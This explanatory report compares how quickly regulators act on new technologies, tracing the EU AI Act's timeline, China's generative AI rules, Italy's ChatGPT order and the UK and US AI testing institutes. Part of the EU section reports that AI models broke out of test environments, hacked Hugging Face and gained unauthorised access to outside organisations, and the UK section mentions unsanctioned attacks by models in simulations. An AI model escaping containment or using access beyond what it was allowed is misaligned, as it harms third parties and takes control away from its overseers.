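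The FCC could act on AI voices within 12 weeks because, 32 years earlier, Congress had banned artificial voices in general rather than a particular machine. The UK's financial regulator had no such law that let it require affordability checks on buy-now-pay-later loans. A government that lets new products launch without permission and corrects problems later therefore needs broad laws already in force and an agency willing to use them.

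Prior approval is easier to defend when a mistake would be irreversible and the regulator has a deadline. Pakes noted that the FCC's procedures gave it no reason to let new services start on time. One remedy would be to let a company begin a small trial if the agency had not answered its application within, say, six months. Under that rule, AT&T could have started building its Chicago trial in January 1976, 14 months earlier than it did.

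## The EU AI Act, from first strategy to enforcement

The FCC could apply a 1991 law to AI voices within 12 weeks. The European Union had no general law on AI, so it wrote one, the AI Act. The European Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018. In August 2026, 99 months later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against companies that develop models such as those behind ChatGPT. Its original bill mainly covered high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no chapter on such models. Companies won't have to follow the high-risk rules until December 2027.

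### Eight years, step by step

| Step | Date | Months since the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its AI strategy | 25 April 2018 | 0 |
| Commission appoints an expert group | June 2018 | 2 |
| Commission publishes a white paper | 19 February 2020 | 22 |
| Commission proposes the AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 36 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 55 |
| Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 67 |
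| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 75 |
| Prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 81 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 87 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 99 |
| Duties for high-risk uses apply | 2 December 2027 | 115 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 | 123 |

The Commission spent the first three years working out what to regulate. Its group of 52 experts published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. In its 2020 white paper, the Commission suggested binding rules for high-risk uses, and the consultation drew more than 1,200 responses.

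That consultation is the closest equivalent to the opening of a market study. The first duties applied 59 months after the white paper. The equivalent time was 70 months for buy-now-pay-later credit in the UK and 86 for Google search. But the AI Act's first duties were mostly bans on eight practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), and most AI companies probably had little to change.

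### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The 2021 proposal classified AI by what people use it for. It sought to ban a few practices, place detailed duties on high-risk uses, and require chatbots to tell users they were talking to a machine. This approach doesn't fit general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify. The same language model can write a poem, sort job applications or answer a medical question, and other companies can build it into their own products.

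The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service.

On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed a negotiating position that already had articles on general-purpose AI, though it left the details to the Commission. ChatGPT made regulating this kind of AI more urgent. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of general-purpose models. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, and the dispute threatened the whole negotiation until a compromise in December 2023.

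The compromise has two levels of obligations. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and with the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

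The Commission can change that threshold without a new law by adopting a "delegated act". The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT came out. Negotiators reached an agreement after 12 months, the text became law eight months later, and companies then had 12 months to prepare. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

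### Missing standards and missing authorities

The high-risk duties depend on harmonised standards and national authorities, which the duties for models mostly don't. Harmonised standards are technical documents that explain how to meet a legal requirement, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. The national authorities are needed to supervise the many firms that make or use high-risk systems.

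The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act. The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. According to the Parliament's briefing, the rest were still under development that month.

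Most national governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to set up their authorities and tell the Commission whom to contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had given it a contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai that cites the Parliament's researchers.

MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had opposed delaying the Act but stressed that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place. Neither condition was met, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators dropped the link to the standards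 and kept the two dates.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the final amendments, attributes them to delays in establishing standards and authorities. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, although the Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the adoption date. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

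| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendments | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight prohibitions | February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes, except for older models |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
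| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | No |

The changes to the AI Act loosened one obligation already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, finds that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is right apart from this obligation.

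The later dates also widen an exemption. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before then exempts all later units of the same model. For example, an employer could buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that never had to meet the high-risk rules, because the developer sold the first copy in November 2027 and did not change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Developers who update their software often will probably lose the exemption, so it mostly helps products that stay the same, which may also have the oldest safeguards.

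Legislators used the same amendments to ban nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. The Commission had not proposed this ban, but the apps were spreading quickly. The ban covers systems designed to make such images, and general image generators that can predictably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies had to comply from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendments.

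### When the AI Office could oversee models

The European AI Office, a department of the Commission that opened in early 2024, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It did not have all four parts of oversight capacity until August 2026.

| Part of oversight capacity | Date for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | Recruited from 2024 |
| Binding duties on firms | 2 August 2025 |
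| Power to demand information and test models | 2 August 2026 |
| Fines | 2 August 2026 |

For a year, companies therefore had duties that the Commission could not enforce, since its powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines began only in August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the meantime, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

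The year may still have been useful to companies. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the AI Office, describes the office's approach at the time as very cooperative. Companies could also follow a voluntary code of practice, which came out in July 2025. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models and points companies to the code instead. This let the duties for these models start without waiting for the standards bodies, although following the code doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards would.

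The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. The figures of 40 and 36 may come from different dates or ways of counting.

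Either number is larger than the biggest teams in the ICN's survey of market studies, which had up to 25 people. But each of those teams studied one market and wrote one report, while the AI Office has to keep up with new models from several companies and is still working out how to test them. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it asked outside experts how to evaluate the most advanced models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The preamble to the amendments states that the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff, but the preamble is not binding, and the amendments provide no money.

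The Commission's formal powers, at least, are strong. Since August it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most applications that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these applications, the office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates.

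### The first requests and the first test case

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026) that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it.

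The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Voluntary supervision had therefore failed with dozens of companies in its first year, on one of the simplest duties in the chapter. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

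A harder case had already begun in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

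Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, summarised the report three days later without independent confirmation. Virkkunen said publicly that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. The AI Office does not appear to have fined any company by early December.

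Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside the laboratory, but these experiments reached other companies' computers. The case for exemption may also be weaker if the model was already on the market, because the duty to manage its risks then applied. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). If a court disagreed, the EU would have to amend the Act again.

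### Can a law catch up midway?

The chapter on general-purpose models is good evidence that it can. The Commission had not planned for these models in 2021, yet its powers over them took effect 16 months before the first high-risk duties, which it had planned from the start. There are few providers of advanced models, and one office in Brussels supervises them all. The amendments show that the EU can also legislate faster. They took just over eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39 for the original Act, even though legislators added the ban on nudification apps.

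The EU was also lucky that it legislated slowly, since legislators could not have known that this would help. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, before the Parliament and the Council had agreed on the text. If they had finished in early 2022, the Act would have had a thin chapter on general-purpose models or none, and the Commission would have had to start again.

The high-risk rules, by contrast, will apply at the earliest 79 months after the Commission proposed them in April 2021. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later start does not reduce those demands. People who want stricter rules can also object to the delay, because it lets employers and banks keep using these systems without the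 Act's safeguards.

Waiting for the standards was still defensible. Without them, a small company that makes recruitment software would have had to guess what the law required, and in most member states it was unclear which authority would check compliance. But the Commission knew by April 2025 that the standards were late and took seven more months to propose a change. Companies then had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing whether that date would change.

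The new dates could slip too. In December 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard in more than three years and had a year left to finish the rest. Legislators chose fixed dates so that companies could plan. The duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready, unless the EU changes the law again.

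## AI rules and AI testing bodies set up within months

China's binding rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, four months after officials published a draft and almost two years before the EU's first duties for general-purpose models. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT ten days after a data breach, and the British government had a team testing AI models within about eight months of announcing the team. These are the strongest counter-examples to the slow cases so far, although each government built only some parts of its oversight capacity quickly.

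### Four months from draft to duty in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved a final version internally 13 days after comments closed, according to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The CAC and six other agencies jointly issued the final text, dated 10 July. More than half of the 90 days between the two texts came after the CAC's own approval, when it was probably settling the wording with the other agencies.

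The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called three months "unusually quick" for the generative AI measures. It also noted that they are a national regulation, not a law, so China's legislature did not have to pass them.

Officials softened much of the draft.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
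| Illegal output | Make sure within three months that the model doesn't produce it again | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination of the service | Suspension, plus any penalties in older laws |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Checking users' real identity | Required | Not required |

The law firm Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) reports the last change. Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other companies had given their views on the draft, and Sun and Zeng think this influenced the result. Guaranteeing that all training data is accurate would have been practically impossible for a model trained on the internet.

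The CAC also tightened some provisions. The measures now cover foreign services that people in China can reach, and the CAC can have those services blocked. Inspectors can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical support.

The CAC could move fast because it had already built most of the regulatory system. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, a procedure the CAC had created for recommendation algorithms in 2022. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated text, images and sound, had applied since January 2023. The legal label for AI companies, "producers of online information content", came from 2019 rules and replaced a new, undefined term in the draft.

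By 4 September, 20 days after China's measures took effect, 11 companies had reportedly registered and received approval to offer their services. The technical standards came later. In the summer of 2023, a government committee was still listing the ones it planned to write, and only three of the 48 were specifically about generative AI. China's duties began before the standards were ready, whereas the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because its standards were late.

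However, the measures mainly concern the safety of content in services open to the public, as Zou and Zhang note. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory's test environment.

### Italy's ten days and three years

On 20 March 2023 a breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

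The Garante didn't need a new rule, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since 2018. It didn't need to test the model either, because anyone who opened an account could see that OpenAI did not check users' ages. The regulator therefore got OpenAI to change its product within a month, but the rest of the case went badly for the regulator.

| Step | Date | Months since the restriction |
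|---|---|---|
| Garante restricts ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 0 |
| Garante opens formal proceedings | January 2024 | 10 |
| Irish regulator recognises OpenAI's Irish company as its EU base | 15 February 2024 | 11 |
| Garante decides on a €15 million fine | 2 November 2024 | 19 |
| Court of Rome suspends the decision | 21 March 2025 | 24 |
| Court of Rome annuls the decision | 18 March 2026 | 36 |

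The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also fined the company for not reporting the breach and for not running an information campaign the regulator had ordered earlier.

The court did not rule on any of this. Under the GDPR, if a company has a main base in the EU, the regulator in that country leads its cross-border cases. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before February 2024. The court held that any unfinished case had to move to Ireland once OpenAI had a recognised base there, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). If the Garante had issued its decision within ten and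 a half months of restricting ChatGPT, the case would not have had to move.

The court's reasoning, released in May, shows that the judgment did not overturn the substance of the decision, and the Irish regulator can still examine the allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the judgment, had wrongly said that it did. But PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls the fine the only one ever imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product, so its annulment left Europe with none.

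The quick part of the Italian case would be easier to repeat than the slow part, because national regulators can still take provisional measures in urgent cases even if another country's regulator is in charge.

### The British and American testing institutes

The British government announced a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI published its first report on trends in advanced AI in December 2025. The report drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so testing must have begun around the end of 2023, about eight months after the government announced the taskforce.

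By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute said it had over 100, received £66 million in funding a year, and tested leading models before their release. The UK took a year or two to hire people who can test AI systems, less than the 29 months between accepting the CMA's findings and introducing a digital markets bill.

The institute has kept up with new models. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cybersecurity tests, and has tightened the security of its evaluations. Such work is expensive, and AISI has warned that lower-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget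 tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

AISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a company, so it depends on developers' cooperation. When an MP asked in June 2025 whether testing before release would become mandatory, the minister, Clark, replied that the government would bring forward AI legislation (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A year later the institute still had no regulatory powers, and in October Taylor reported that calls for regulation were growing (*The UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026).

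Ministers do pay attention to AISI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter it had sent to a parliamentary committee. AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on principles for AI in 2027.

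The American counterpart, housed in the US standards agency NIST, opened at about the same time. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

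CAISI's agreements are voluntary, like AISI's, but it is much smaller. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding at about $15 million for the year and reported that AISI had almost six times as much money and over three times as many staff. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre's website has since listed an assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the restriction was either partial or temporary.

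In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its AI models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic later regained permission to offer them. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision.

### Scientific reports on a faster schedule

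Governments at the first international AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023, commissioned a scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared after six months and the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The full report took just under 15 months from the summit, close to the average for a market study. More than 100 experts worked on it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.

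The report was already slightly out of date when it came out, because OpenAI had announced o3, a model trained to reason step by step, after the writers finished. Bengio added a note about it. By autumn the editors had decided that a yearly report was too slow, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explains. They published a short update on capabilities on 15 October 2025 and another on managing risks on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025), then a second full edition in February 2026.

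The updates show that experts can publish findings more often while still producing the full report. The experts avoid one of the slowest parts of a regulator's work because the report makes no specific policy recommendations and isn't binding. But they can't order companies to answer questions, so a company can withhold an alarming test result from them.

The United Nations took longer to set up its scientific panel on AI. Member states agreed to create the panel in September 2024, the General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members, with the United States voting against. The process took 17 months, longer than Bengio's group had needed to produce a full report. Bengio's group could start as soon as the British government had chosen a chair, while the UN had to agree on how to choose its experts. The General Assembly asked the panel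 to report yearly, although Bengio and his colleagues had just found that schedule too slow.

### Weak powers, old laws and one-party rule

One could object that these governments were fast only because they avoided the difficult part of regulation.

| Body | Power to demand information | Staff able to test systems | Binding duties on firms | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's regulators | August 2023 | Unclear | August 2023 | August 2023 |
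| Italy's Garante | Already had it | Not needed in March 2023 | Already in force | Already had it, but lost the fine |
| UK institute | None | From about the end of 2023 | None | None |
| US centre | None | By 2024 | None | None of its own |

The objection is largely right about the institutes. A company has no reason to sue a body that can't give it orders, and the government could create one without a vote in Parliament. The institutes have still been useful. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. But a company can refuse testing if it expects a bad result.

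Italy could act quickly because it used existing law, as did the FCC when it ruled on AI voices. Existing law also explains much of China's speed. But Italy's Garante could act only within privacy law, so it could examine whether OpenAI had a right to use personal data, not whether the model could help someone break into a bank.

China's political system is the best reason not to expect other countries to move as fast. Its regulators adopted binding rules without a legislative vote and with little risk that a court would suspend them. The comment period was about as long as a US agency's, but the CAC did not have to prepare its rule to survive a lawsuit.

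Chinese companies still contested the draft and got several of its strictest duties removed. One-party rule also doesn't make all lawmaking fast. In May 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a full AI law on its legislative plan, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), but China had not passed one by the end of 2025.

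## How far each technology had spread by the time rules applied

The FCC spent 15 years on mobile phones, longer than any other regulator in these cases, but almost nobody had a cellular phone when its rules arrived because nobody could sell the service without them. California's chatbot law took effect less than four months after the FTC opened its study, when most American teenagers were already using chatbots. Judging whether rules came early or late therefore requires adoption figures as well as dates.

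### The cases in one table

Months run from the public opening of each proceeding, and "no figure" marks missing data.

| Technology and place | Opened | Fact-finding, months | First duty, months | Adoption at opening | Adoption at report | Adoption at first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, US | 1968 | No single report | About 180 | None | No single report | Practically none |
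| High-speed trading, US (trading halts) | May 2010 | 5 | 1 | 60–73% of share trading (2009) | No figure | No figure |
| High-speed trading, US (audit trail) | May 2010 | 5 | 121 | 60–73% of share trading (2009) | No figure | No figure |
| Google search, UK | July 2019 | 12 | 86 | Over 90% of searches | Over 90% of searches | No figure |
| Generative AI, EU | February 2020 | 14 | 65 | Practically none | Practically none | 32% of workers (early 2026) |
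| Buy-now-pay-later, UK | September 2020 | 5 | 70 | About 9% of adults | About 9% of adults | 20% of adults (May 2024) |
| Social media, US | December 2020 | 45 | None from the study | 72% of adults (2021) | No matching figure | No duty |
| ChatGPT, Italy | March 2023 | Under 1 | Under 1 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Generative AI, China | April 2023 | None published | 4 | No figure | None published | No figure |
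| AI-voiced calls, US | November 2023 | 3 | 3 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Companion chatbots, US | September 2025 | Unfinished after 15 | None from the FTC | 49% of adults under 65 | Unfinished (55% in May 2026) | No duty |

The EU timeline starts with the white paper, and its fact-finding stage ends with the Commission's proposal. The timeline covers the duty on general-purpose models.

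The percentages count different things (trades, searches, workers, adults), so they can't be used to rank the cases. Only the Google search, buy-now-pay-later and chatbot rows give similar measures at two dates. The chatbot figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), because the rate outside work suits a study of companionship better than the overall rate. The EU figure covers six European countries, including the UK, and dates from about six months after the duties on models began.

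Three of these technologies were already close to saturation when the regulator started. In 2025, 71% of American adults used Facebook and 84% used YouTube, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Social media use had grown by only about two percentage points a year over the previous decade, so many new users can't have joined even during a 45-month study. During a long study of a mature product, the product usually changes more than the number of users. Google's AI summaries, for example, did not exist when the CMA opened its study in 2019.

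### How many people start using a technology during a study

For technologies that are still spreading, the logistic curve gives a rough estimate of future use. Suppose 45% of adults use a technology when a study opens, adoption can eventually reach 100%, and the logistic growth rate is 0.4 a year, about the recent rate for generative AI in the US. Over five years, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a factor of e^(0.4 × 5), or 7.39, from 0.82 to 6.05. At that point, 86% of adults use the technology.

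| Adoption at opening | r per year | Ceiling | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.40 | 100% | 55% | 65% | 86% |
| 45% | 0.12 | 100% | 48% | 51% | 60% |
| 45% | 0.40 | 80% | 53% | 59% | 72% |
| 45% | 0.12 | 80% | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| 5% | 0.40 | 100% | 7% | 10% | 28% |

At the personal computer's growth rate (r = 0.12), adoption rises by at most 15 percentage points during a five-year inquiry. At generative AI's rate (r = 0.4), it rises by at most 10 points during a one-year inquiry, or about 0.8 of a point for each month of delay. Both figures assume that adoption has a ceiling of 100%.

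The ceiling matters less than the table suggests. A curve with an 80% ceiling that also rises from 45% to 55% in a year has an r of 0.54. Starting at 45%, it reaches 63% after two years and 76% after five, so a regulator who expects to take two years can nearly ignore the ceiling.

The last row is the least reliable, because generative AI use in the US grew far faster in its first 21 months than this curve predicts. A regulator who opened a study in those months and expected 7% adoption a year later would have guessed far too low.

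The share of adults under 65 who use generative AI outside work rose from 45.9% in May 2025 to 54.8% in May 2026, which gives an r of 0.36. At that rate, the share will be about 66% by September 2027, within the year Ferguson named for the report on the FTC's study. If the study takes as long as the one on social media, the share will be about 78% when the report comes out in June 2029.

National figures also hide large differences between age groups. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who used ChatGPT rose only from 58% to 61% between 2025 and 2026, while the share among those 65 and over rose from 10% to 19%, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). Pew changed its question in 2026, so the small rise among young adults may not be real, but the near doubling among older people probably is. A year's delay therefore matters little for a rule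 that protects young adults, most of whom already use chatbots, but much more for one that protects older people.

### Most of the time came after the fact-finding

In the four cases where a regulator first reported and a new duty followed years later, fact-finding took a small part of the time.

| Case | Fact-finding, months | Later steps, months | Later steps as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
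| Generative AI, EU | 14 | 51 | 78% |
| Google search, UK | 12 | 74 | 86% |
| Buy-now-pay-later, UK | 5 | 65 | 93% |
| Audit trail, US | 5 | 116 | 96% |

Even if the CMA had found all its facts about Google in a day, the first duty would have come more than six years later. In the EU, the share of time taken by the later steps depends on the starting point. It is 59% counting from the 2018 strategy, because that count includes the nearly two years the Commission spent on guidelines and expert advice before the white paper.

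Regulators were responsible for only some of the later steps. In both British cases, changing the law took ministers and Parliament more than half of the total time. By contrast, the SEC already had the power to order the audit trail, but it then waited for the exchanges to build it.

The FTC's studies usually end in a report rather than a rule, so fact-finding is the whole proceeding, and a faster study would get its findings to legislators sooner. Italy's regulator, and the FCC in its ruling on AI voices, found the facts and acted on them in practically one step.

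Regulating sooner does not always mean fewer users when the duty begins. The FCA took 12 months after the law changed to impose its first duty on buy-now-pay-later lenders. If Parliament had changed the law as soon as Woolard reported in February 2021, the duty would have begun around February 2022. About 17% of adults used these loans in the year to May 2022, compared with 20% in the latest survey. Nearly as many people would have been using the loans, but they would have borrowed far less before the checks began.

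### Four explanations of speed

Regulators may act quickly because the law gives them a deadline, they already have the power they need, the task is narrow, or a public shock forces them to act. The table lists the nine proceedings that led to a duty, sorted by how long the duty took.

| Case | Months to first duty | Legal deadline | Existing power | Narrow scope | Public shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
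| ChatGPT, Italy | Under 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, a data breach |
| Trading halts, US | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the 2010 crash |
| AI-voiced calls, US | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but midway |
| Generative AI, China | 4 | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Generative AI, EU | 65 | No | No | No | ChatGPT, midway |
| Buy-now-pay-later, UK | 70 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google search, UK | 86 | For the study only | No | No | No |
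| Audit trail, US | 121 | On the exchanges, who missed it | Yes | No | Yes, the 2010 crash |
| Mobile phones, US | About 180 | No | Yes | No | No |

In the three quickest cases, the regulator had both an existing power and a narrow task, which was true of none of the five slow cases. The UK's instalment lenders presented a narrow problem, but the FCA had no power over them. The FCC had full power over radio frequencies, but it had to divide them among whole industries. This combination fits the cases better than any single explanation, though nine cases can't prove it. The entries are also judgements, and anyone who knows how long a case took will be tempted to call the quick ones narrow.

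Of the cases here, the 2010 crash comes closest to an experiment on public shock, because one agency responded to it with both trading halts, which took five weeks, and the audit trail, which took ten years. A public shock can therefore get a regulator to start quickly without ensuring that it finishes quickly.

The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study by Jason and Susan Yackee of all 14,495 non-routine rules that US agencies began between 1988 and 2006. Rules that went to the White House for review generally moved faster than others, and the Yackees suspected that this was because agencies paid them more attention. Review seemed to delay only the few rules that were already stuck for other reasons.

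The three quickest regulators used general laws already in force, on privacy, telephone calls and securities markets. How a law gives an agency power also matters when the agency has to write a new rule. Poli Sci Data's *How Congressional Delegation Shapes How Fast Agencies Regulate* summarises a study of nearly 350 US statutes, which found that agencies regulated faster when Congress gave an explicit command than when it delegated broadly. A broad law is therefore most useful to an agency that can apply it as it stands, as the FCC did with AI voices. If the agency needs a new rule, an instruction to write that rule is more useful.

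A lack of legal power does not always delay rules by five years, either. The EU's ban on nudification apps became binding just over a year after the Commission proposed the wider amendments, because legislators could add the ban to a bill already in progress.

The CMA finished its study of Google one day before its statutory deadline, so the deadline probably kept the study short. Ministers and Parliament had no deadline, and they took 54 months to make the law and bring it into force.

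Gersen's *Deadlines in administrative law* reports that deadlines make US agencies only modestly faster, and that agencies with a deadline use interim final rules more often. Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied rules proposed over ten years and found that agencies were more likely to finish a rule if it had a statutory deadline. However, the agencies' own target dates for such rules were less accurate, because they finished later than they had forecast. Agencies met only half of the deadlines that Congress set over two decades, according to R Street Institute's *Opportunity Denied*.

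Even the modest gain may not come from the deadline itself. *A Race for the Regs* shows that when one party controls both Congress and the White House, Congress sets more deadlines and agencies finish rules faster. Some rules with deadlines would thus have moved quickly anyway, because the politicians in charge agreed on them. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, examined the rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012 and attributed their timing to political feasibility and agency capacity.

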